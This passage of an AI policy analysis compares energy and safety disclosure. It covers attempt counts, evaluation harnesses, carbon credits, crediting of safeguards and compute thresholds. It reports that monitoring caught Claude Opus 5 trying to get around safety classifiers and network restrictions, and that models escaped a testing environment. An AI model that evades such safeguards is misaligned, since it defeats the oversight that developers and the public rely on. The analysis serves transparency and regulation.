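Capability tests have a similar problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each model and used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on one try, at least once in 16 tries (four at each question in a group), and on all 16.

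| Model | One try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try. If a report gave only the chance of at least one success, the best and worst models in the table would look almost the same.

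These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong during development. A single person answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. As with prompt injection, the single-try rate is a poor predictor of results over repeated tries. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries right on only 49% of questions. The actual figure was 80.5%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

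The right statistic for a safety report depends on the danger. For hacking, the chance of at least one success is usually the most relevant, because an attacker can try again and see when an attack has worked. For a safeguard, the relevant figure is the chance that it holds every time. Biological weapons are harder to judge. Someone with a hundred different sets of instructions for making a pathogen may have no easy way to tell which is correct, so the best of a hundred answers would overstate the danger.

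### The conditions of the test

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. This software, called a harness, controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its private reasoning and condensed long conversations.

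OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It had a serious argument for preferring that kind of harness. OpenAI had already objected, over its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, that the standard version discarded reasoning that its models retain in its own products. ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same conditions for every company for fairness, as The Decoder reported. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while OpenAI's is better for finding out what its customers can do with one.

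Confusion starts when a single list mixes scores from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without naming the harness. The July score came from the standard harness, but the September score did not. On the standard harness, scores rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize has since promised to report both results on its leaderboard with clear labels.

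The amount of computing a model is allowed also affects its score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of getting all 16 answers right rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort.

A developer advertising a model wants the harness, effort and number of attempts that produce the highest score. When it tests whether the model can help with a cyberattack, it has the opposite incentive, because a low score means fewer safeguards and an easier release. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, the analysis of a finished program without its source code. If the attempts were independent, its average on one attempt could have been anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. OpenAI's choice of four attempts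 gave a fuller picture of the danger, but a developer that wanted to play down its model's hacking skills could have reported only the score on the first attempt.

One remedy is to require developers to test for danger under conditions at least as favourable to the model as those behind their advertised scores. If a company advertises a score achieved with preserved reasoning and maximum effort, it should test the model's hacking ability with the same settings.

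Reports must also name the model version behind each result, because the result is hard to use without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic states which one it used in each section. It also tested whether a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, could run an influence campaign. Tests without safeguards best show what a model could do if someone removed or evaded them, while tests of the public version best show what ordinary users will encounter.

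### Rates without counts

Some safety figures, like Google's median, are reported without a total. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. The summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card gives the same upper bound for similar behaviour.

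Neither summary states how many completions Anthropic monitored. The limit would allow up to 1,000 incidents in 10 million completions, and up to 100,000 in a billion. Both cards give the same upper limit and no actual rate, so a reader of the summaries can't tell whether the behaviour became more common between July and September.

A summary can also be selective in what it emphasises. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that Anthropic reported declines in safety, including weaker resistance to prompt injection, quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic is more forthcoming in the summary of the later 5.1 card, where it reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in its automated behavioural tests,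 and that the company had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low.

### Sums and rare disasters

The comparison with energy fails in an important respect. Total energy is a sum, so it equals the mean energy per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. A prompt that uses a thousand times the normal amount adds a thousand times as much to the total, and the mean fully accounts for it. If regulators could have only one per-prompt statistic for energy, it should be the mean.

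No such statistic exists for catastrophic risk. A regulator could in theory multiply the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and add up the results, but nobody knows the probabilities, and the harms range in severity from an agent skipping a permission check to an attack that kills thousands of people. A developer could cut the number of minor incidents by 90% and improve its average while the chance of a disaster went up.

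Rare safety failures are also much harder to measure than rare prompts that use a lot of energy, which a meter records whenever they arrive. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Attackers don't resemble ordinary users, because they search for inputs that make a model fail. Once they find one, a failure that almost never happens by accident can happen every time they use it.

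A safety report, unlike an energy report, needs to describe the worst results. A successful bypass that gave detailed help with a weapon deserves its own account, even if it was the only success in 10,000 attempts.

### What a rule should require

For energy, a rule should require companies to report the mean, the median and high percentiles, such as the 90th and 99th, along with the number of prompts and the total energy. Separate figures for chat, reasoning, agents, images and video would help customers whose use differs from the average. Garland and Heneghan also want companies to state the length of requests and answers. Otherwise, a model that wrote shorter, less useful answers could appear more efficient.

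For safety, the equivalent of a distribution is a separate result for each setting and type of attack, including the worst, instead of one average. Each result should come with the number of attempts and scenarios, the model version, the safeguards, the harness and the reasoning effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published evaluations but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them, so most developers would have to disclose more than they do now. The report should also give the total exposure, such as how many responses the company monitored and how many incidents it found. If the number of responses is commercially sensitive, the number of incidents would still be informative.

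Requiring more attempts costs money. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and an experiment with human volunteers can't be repeated a hundred times. A sensible rule would set the number of attempts for each kind of test. Developers could report results for automated attacks at one, ten and a hundred attempts, while they might run an expensive trial once and state clearly how uncertain the result is.

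The developer should also have to choose the settings before it sees the scores. Otherwise it could run a test many ways and publish only the most convenient result, even if it described the conditions accurately. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was the highest of six scores at different reasoning settings, and the lowest was 96.7%. The setting made little difference there, but on the standard harness the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize published all twelve scores, and a rule could require developers to publish the score for every setting they try.

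## Fixing how purchases and safeguards are credited

Some companies publish figures that include a credit for their own efforts. Google lowers its reported carbon emissions to account for its clean-energy purchases, and a developer that adds safeguards to a model may report a lower risk. A disclosure rule has to specify whether companies report the figure before the credit, after it or both, and what evidence they need to claim the credit.

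### Two carbon figures for one prompt

A company's location-based emissions are its electricity use multiplied by the average emissions rate of the grids where it operates. It usually lowers its market-based figure with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of clean generation. It can get these through a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm, or buy them separately from the electricity.

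Elsworth and colleagues published both factors for Google's data centres but used only the market-based ones in their results.

| Grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based factor | 366 | 345 |
| Credit for clean-energy purchases | 231 | 251 |
| Market-based factor | 135 | 94 |

Google's median prompt used 0.24 Wh, or 0.00024 kilowatt-hours, so with the 2024 factors its electricity emissions were:

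market-based: 0.00024 × 94 = 0.023 g

location-based: 0.00024 × 345 = 0.083 g

Other emissions, mainly from making the hardware, add 0.010 g in both cases. Google's published total is therefore 0.03 g, while the location-based total would be about 0.09 g.

The method also affects the trend. Google reports that electricity emissions per median prompt fell 47-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Its calculation uses the previous calendar year's factor for each date:

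market-based: 33 × (135 ÷ 94) = 47-fold

location-based: 33 × (366 ÷ 345) = 35-fold

Both include the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the additional improvement to clean-energy purchases and to where Google ran its computing. The purchases probably account for most of it, because the location-based factor fell by only 6%.

Readers can easily mistake a carbon figure for an energy figure. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting, reproduces Google's emissions chart with a caption that describes the 47-fold fall as a reduction in energy cost. The white paper recommends reporting electricity use alongside emissions, which is a good safeguard against this mistake.

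Alphabet, Google's parent, reported company-wide emissions from purchased energy in 2025 of 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million tonnes by the market-based method, so crediting its purchases lowered the total by 81%. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% that year while its electricity use rose by 37%.

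The Kairos Fellowship told Computer Weekly that Google had reported a 12% fall in data centre emissions by using clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". "Obscure" is too strong for the Gemini paper, which contains everything needed to calculate the location-based figure. Google also followed an accepted standard, and a purely location-based figure would give a company no credit for financing a wind farm on another grid. But few readers will do the calculation, and Google could have put both figures in its summary.

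The criticism is stronger for supply chains, which produce about half of big technology companies' emissions. The NewClimate Institute (2026) points out that current guidelines require location-based figures for these emissions, but Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft use certificates and market-based accounting. It warns that the reductions they report may not reflect real cuts in emissions.

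Location-based figures also have gaps, because they use grid averages that do not reflect emissions from a data centre's own generators. According to the white paper, about 30% of planned US data centre capacity is due to have its own power generation, mostly from natural gas. If the operator owns the generators, their emissions are normally reported in a separate category for direct emissions, so a rule that covered only purchased electricity would miss them.

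### Water at the data centre and the power station

Elsworth and colleagues calculate water use from energy use, leaving out the building's overhead:

water per prompt = (0.24 Wh − 0.02 Wh) × 1.15 mL per Wh = 0.25 mL

Google reports 0.26 mL, or about five drops, and the small difference is probably due to rounding. The 1.15 mL covers water that evaporates while cooling Google's data centres, but not the water that many power stations evaporate to generate electricity.

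Google leaves out the water used by the power stations that supply it, which is hard to reconcile with counting their carbon emissions. Its general reason for excluding things, that it does not control them, would apply equally to both. It has a better argument for counting the water at its own sites separately, because water shortages are local and Google chooses how to cool each building. Counting only the water it consumes, about 80% of what it withdraws, also makes sense because evaporated water is no longer available to the site's neighbours.

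Google's estimate leaves out the water that power stations consume, which makes its comparison with other estimates uneven. Elsworth and colleagues describe their result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. Mistral's 45 mL comes from a life-cycle assessment, a method that normally includes a product's supply chain. Still, the water consumed by power stations can't account for most of the gap. Assuming power stations consume 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, they would add 0.48 mL to Google's estimate per prompt, bringing it to 0.74 mL. To reach 45 mL, they would have to consume nearly 190 litres per kilowatt-hour.

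Counting only on-site water could also encourage the wrong choice of cooling. Google cools with water partly because it saves electricity. It plans to use air cooling at new sites in dry regions and expects its water figure there to approach zero eventually. Air cooling makes sense where water is scarce, but it needs more electricity, which can increase water use at power stations. The on-site figure would reflect the water saved at the data center but not the extra water used at power stations.

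Companies claim credits for water as well. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that in 2025 Microsoft returned more water to watersheds worldwide than it withdrew. A global surplus does not help a town whose watershed has lost water. Microsoft says its larger objective is to replace water where it came from.

Google's paper also gives conflicting carbon and water figures for its narrow method, which counts only the AI chips. The text gives 0.01 g of CO2e and 0.15 mL of water, but the results table gives 0.02 g and 0.12 mL. Google's formulas support the table. Adding 0.009 g for electricity and 0.007 g for hardware gives 0.016 g, which rounds to 0.02 g, and multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.15 mL per Wh gives about 0.12 mL. Readers can work this out only because Google published its inputs, and a disclosure rule should require companies to do so.

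### The dispute over hourly matching

The market-based method comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standards body overseen by two nonprofits. Its 2015 guidance requires companies with energy contracts to report both the market-based and the location-based figure. But the market-based rules let a company use certificates from any time in the same year and from a wide area. The Protocol acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions using certificates that may not help clean up the grid.

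In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed stricter rules. According to its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), large organizations would have to match their electricity use with clean generation hour by hour, and the power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply them. Smaller organizations could continue with annual matching, and everyone would still report both location-based and market-based emissions.

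Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 2,400 a day. Its owner buys 2,400 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated during ten daylight hours. With annual matching, the owner can claim 100% clean electricity. With hourly matching, the purchase covers only those ten hours, so the owner can claim 1,000 megawatt-hours, or 42%.

Technology companies disagree about the proposal. McDonnell (2025), in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint*, reported that Google supported stricter matching, as did Constellation, which operates nuclear plants and would benefit from demand for power at night. Amazon and Meta defended the existing approach. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 more than 60 companies, including Amazon, Apple and General Motors, asked for some of the stricter requirements to be optional.

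Supporters of hourly matching object that the current rules allow impossible claims. McDonnell explains that under those rules a company could power a new data centre with gas, buy cheap credits from an existing Texas wind farm and call the project zero-carbon. Matthew Brander, a former member of the GHG Protocol's working group, told Insurance Journal that companies can claim electricity they could not physically have used. An open letter published by the Clean Air Task Force (2026) acknowledges that the new rule would make zero emissions harder to reach and presents this as a strength.

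Opponents reply that nobody can trace electricity through a grid, so matching it by hour is partly a fiction too. They would rather direct money to wherever it displaces the most fossil fuel. *A proposed clean-energy rule could shake up corporate America—and your portfolio* (Feibus, 2026) cites a study commissioned by Meta, which found that the new rule would draw the company's investment towards California, which already has more solar power each spring than it can use, and discourage it in the Midwest, where coal still generates 30% of the electricity. Meta has an interest in this result, but the problem is real because a rule that rewards local purchases gives a company less reason to clean up grids elsewhere.

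The evidence on existing purchases is mixed. *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that academics found buying certificates typically did not increase the supply of renewable energy or reduce emissions. McDonnell cites an association of large buyers that says corporate power contracts account for 41% of the renewable capacity added to the US grid in a decade. Both could be true, because a long contract can help a developer finance a new wind farm, while a cheap certificate from an old one mostly adds to its owner's income.

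Only 22% of respondents to the consultation, and 12% of companies, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches. The revision is now part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. The GHG Protocol plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026), so the 2015 guidance still applies.

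The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, also backed away from mandatory hourly matching, making it optional in its June 2026 standard. Engadget's *Tech companies lobbied away stricter rules on gas-powered data centers* reports that the initiative dropped a stricter proposal after lobbying by technology groups. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that major energy users will still have to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation each hour. This is a sensible compromise, because customers can see the gap even if the company does not have to close it.

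A company that tightens its own standard for clean power can report higher emissions as a result. Axios reports that Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% between 2024 and 2025, although its electricity use rose by only 24%. Much of the increase came because Microsoft chose to rely less on certificates from existing projects and more on investments that help to finance new clean power. Microsoft would look much worse than a competitor that kept buying cheap certificates, even if both used the same amount of electricity from the same grids. Location-based figures would show that their underlying emissions were the same.

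### What a model can do and what risk remains

A capability result measured without safeguards is like a location-based figure because it gives no credit for them. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is like a market-based figure. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 need both kinds of assessment. They share the same weights, so one test of underlying abilities can cover both, but each needs its own assessment of the remaining risk because their safeguards differ.

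A government preparing for the theft of a model's weights needs the capability result, while a hospital choosing an AI assistant needs to know the remaining risk.

Developers need the capability result before they decide which safeguards to use. If Google tested the model only with safeguards in place, the model might refuse the questions and appear to fall below the capability level at which its framework requires safeguards. Google could then conclude that the model didn't need the safeguards that had produced the low score.

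A capability result alone can also mislead. If one developer monitors its users and blocks dangerous requests while another does neither, their models could get the same score even though the second product is much riskier. A rule that ignored safeguards would give developers less reason to improve them. Opponents of hourly matching similarly fear that stricter rules would discourage clean-energy purchases.

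Anthropic reported prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without safeguards. In the graphical-interface test, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by about 27%. An attacker with that many attempts would still succeed more than half the time, which readers couldn't tell from the reduction alone.

Those results measure how easily attackers can manipulate the model, not its dangerous skills. The closest equivalent for skills is a test of a "helpful-only" version of the model. A developer could probably comply with California's SB 53 by publishing only a capability result or only an assessment of the remaining risk.

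### Evidence for a safeguard's credit

Unlike a certificate, which shows that a generator produced a certain amount of electricity, a list of safeguards shows only that a company says it has them. OpenAI's supposedly secure testing environment failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face, so any risk assessment that relied on it would have been wrong.

A safeguard that works for one model may not work for the next. Newer models can be easier to manipulate, as Simula found, and some, like Claude Opus 5, try to get around restrictions themselves. A developer should therefore have to test its safeguards with each new model before claiming credit for them.

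Hourly matching also suggests that a safeguard should count only where and when it operates. A filter in a public chatbot doesn't restrict employees who use the model without it, or someone who has stolen the weights. If a company sells the model through both a filtered app and an unfiltered programming interface, it should report the remaining risk for each, because an average would understate the risk from the interface.

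The credit a safeguard gets should depend on the attacker, even when the safeguard is well tested. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts is good protection against someone who tries once, but it is almost useless against someone who can try hundreds of times, unless the company also detects and bans persistent attackers.

A company also can't work out how much protection its safeguards give by adding up their separate results. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both miss the same attacks, for example because the same disguised wording gets past them, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. Developers should therefore test all the safeguards together by having people or software try to break through them.

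The number of requests a filter has blocked is poor evidence of how much harm it has prevented. A developer could report blocking a million questions about pathogens, but if nearly all of them came from students and novelists, the filter may have prevented very little harm. Certificates from old wind farms have a similar weakness, since the electricity might have reached the grid even if no one had bought the certificates.

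Companies can trade energy certificates and count them in megawatt-hours, even if they disagree about what a certificate achieves, but there is no agreed unit for how much a safeguard reduces risk. A filter might make biological misuse harder without affecting a model's ability to escape from a test, and there is no standard way to convert one kind of protection into the other. A rule therefore can't meaningfully require developers to subtract safeguards from capability and publish a net risk, because the result would be a judgement presented as a measurement.

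The GHG Protocol's interim advice is for companies that want to adopt its planned format early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. A safety report could likewise give the capability result without safeguards, the test results with safeguards, and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer should also state which products each credited safeguard covers, which model version the safeguard was tested with and how hard the testers tried to defeat it.

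This would take more work than publishing a single conclusion, especially when expert testers need weeks to look for ways around the safeguards. A rule could limit the full requirement to dangers where the developer relies on safeguards to call a model safe. If the model is too weak to help with a biological weapon without safeguards, the capability result is enough.

If a credited safeguard later fails, the developer should withdraw the credit and revise its assessment of the remaining risk. The capability result would still stand, and readers could use it to judge how much harm the failure might allow.

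## Setting and measuring compute thresholds

Testing a model with and without its safeguards can take experts weeks, so lawmakers don't require it of every developer. They need a way to identify which models warrant it, preferably before training ends. Most have chosen training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance.

### An early filter

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain this choice. The Commission found it impractical to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and it wanted a condition that companies could check easily. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of a model multiplied by the amount of data, so it combines both in a single number. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities and says its approach may change. The guidelines do not bind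 companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The main advantage of compute over a capability test is that compute can be estimated before there is a model to test. A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run well ahead, so it knows roughly how much computing the run will take. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training begins.

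Crossing a compute threshold is weak evidence that a particular model is general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10^24 operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model is above the threshold for general-purpose models but doesn't count as one because it can do only a narrow task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually capable.

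In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A threshold can therefore fail by catching harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. If developers who cross it only have to file a short notification, catching a few harmless models adds very little burden, and the threshold can be low. If they have to do months of testing, the threshold has to be higher or the law needs a second filter.

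### The current thresholds

| Who is covered | Training compute | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU: models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | None | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
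| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developers | More than 10^26 | None | Basic transparency duties |
| The same states: large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Heavier duties, including a published safety framework |

The two European thresholds have different legal weight. The 10^25 figure is in *Article 51* of the AI Act, which presumes that any general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities". The 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines. The Commission had suggested 10^22 in a working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it had used as reference points were unrepresentative, because academics and nonprofits had built them for research.

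The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act in July 2026 but none of the articles between them, so the 10^25 threshold did not change.

The American threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under California's SB 53. New York's law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

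A threshold of 10^23 operations covers far more models than one of 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

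### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission describes two methods. One starts from the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

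6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The Commission's example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is:

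370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23

The design formula must be applied carefully to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the active parameters are counted, which is well below Europe's threshold for systemic risk, but 6 × 10^25 if all the parameters are counted, which is well above it.

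The smaller figure is right, because inactive parameters add no arithmetic, and DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours confirm it. 3.3 × 10^24 operations over that time come to about 3.3 × 10^14 per chip per second, which is a believable speed. The larger figure would require each chip to run at about 6 × 10^15, several times faster than it can. A rule should require developers to disclose the inputs to both methods, since a large gap between the two results exposes this kind of mistake.

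### What counts towards the total

The guidelines' general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the exceptions are broad.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
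| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers | No |

If a provider generates 100 samples of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100, because it could not have found the best 10 otherwise. For the lower threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations, providers count only the computing that directly changes the model's parameters.

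A compute threshold can reasonably leave out experiments, although a report on energy use should include them. Experiments improve the final model only through what researchers learn from them, and a developer can't know before training how many it will end up running.

California's statute is shorter. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data or merged models, so two developers could reach different totals in good faith.

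### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 7 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24

This is below 10^25. The developer then uses another 2.5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data:

8.4 × 10^24 + 2.5 × 10^24 = 1.09 × 10^25

The model is now 9% above the European threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. An estimate that counted only initial training would not have shown this.

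The European Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For this model, the true total could be between 7.6 × 10^24 and 1.42 × 10^25, so the estimate can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Leaving out all of the later training would also keep the error within the tolerance, because 2.5 × 10^24 is just under 30% of 8.4 × 10^24. A developer that knowingly left it out would not be using its best judgement, but an outsider who checked only the size of the error would find nothing wrong.

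A rule has to allow for some error in estimates made before training, but it could require developers to report a range and to notify the regulator if the top of the range is above the threshold. The Commission instead asks for one figure to two significant digits, which suggests more precision than a 30% margin supports, although providers also have to describe their method.

The exceptions can matter as much as the arithmetic. If 10^24 of the later operations went into synthetic data and the developer published that data, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^24, putting the model below the threshold without changing its abilities. Few developers would give competitors valuable data just to avoid a notification, but the example shows that the total may have little to do with danger when a model is close to the threshold.

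### Checking compute against energy

Chips use electricity whenever they work, so an energy reading can test a claim about compute. White & Case notes that under European law, a model's energy consumption is already one of the factors that can lead to its classification as a systemic risk.

Take a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Assume also that it draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Then:

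10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs, and the answer varies a lot with it.

| Useful operations per chip per second | Approximate utilisation | Chip-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 | 30% | 93 million | 130 GWh |
| 4 × 10^14 | 40% | 69 million | 97 GWh |
| 5 × 10^14 | 50% | 56 million | 78 GWh |

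A regulator would have to do the reverse and estimate compute from energy. With the same range of speeds, a reading of 97 gigawatt-hours could mean between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The real uncertainty may be slightly smaller, because chips that spend more time waiting also draw less power. The check is useless for a model close to the threshold, but it would catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute.

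The regulator would also need to know which chips the developer used and at what numerical precision they ran. Newer chips do more operations with the same energy, and most chips run much faster when they store numbers in fewer digits. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer that switched to lower precision could do far more operations per gigawatt-hour.

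A regulator using meter readings must also separate the energy used for the counted training from the energy used for everything else. If a developer's training run used 97 gigawatt-hours, and experiments and failed runs took 82.2% of its computing, as they did for Olmo 3, the meters would show about 545 gigawatt-hours for the whole project. Converting all of that into training compute would overstate the training run's compute more than fivefold.

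### Thresholds for data centres

Energy rules generally apply to buildings. The EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts. According to White & Case, Germany's energy efficiency law applies from 300 kilowatts, and European data centres above 1 megawatt must use their waste heat.

The Energy Information Administration, the US energy statistics agency, proposed an annual data centre energy survey on November 27, 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centres whose computers have a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and a total cost of about $1.16 million a year, or roughly $830 each. The notice doesn't state whether answering would be compulsory. Comments are open until January 26, 2027.

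Design capacity is a good basis for a threshold because it is on the building's plans before the site opens. It also doesn't change when the operator switches machines off, so a half-empty site can't drop out of the survey.

These limits are far below the power a site needs to train the largest models. A training run that used 97 gigawatt-hours over four months would draw about 33 megawatts on average, and a 1-megawatt site would need 11 years to supply the same energy. A list of data centres above 1 megawatt would therefore include almost every site that could train a model with 10^26 operations in a reasonable time, along with hundreds that don't train such models. Ebert and colleagues also note that two data centres can report identical emissions even if one runs efficient searches and the other runs reasoning models that use far more energy per query.

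Unlike a size threshold for energy reporting, a compute threshold doesn't limit how dangerous an excluded model can be. A 500-kilowatt data centre can't use more than about 4.4 gigawatt-hours a year, so each smaller site left out of the statistics must use less than that. But a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which the state laws don't cover, could be more dangerous than one trained with twice as many.

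### Splitting and bunching

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. They can do this by splitting, for example by dividing a 900-kilowatt data centre between two subsidiaries and describing it as two sites of 450 kilowatts. They can also do it by bunching, which means choosing a size just under the limit. Many French firms stop at 49 employees because a range of labour rules begins at 50.

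SB 53 blocks the simplest forms of splitting. It counts later training toward the original run's compute, so a developer can't divide the work into stages and count each one separately. It also counts affiliates' revenue with the developer's own, so moving a model into a small subsidiary doesn't lower the revenue that counts. The EU guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after starting its large initial training run as part of the same model.

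The European rule is weaker when another company modifies a model. That company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could use 1.5 × 10^25 to modify it without reaching that limit, although a new model trained with the same amount would count as a systemic risk. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure faces a much lower limit of about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to exceed the limit at present. *SB 1047*, California's first attempt at a safety law, would have set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

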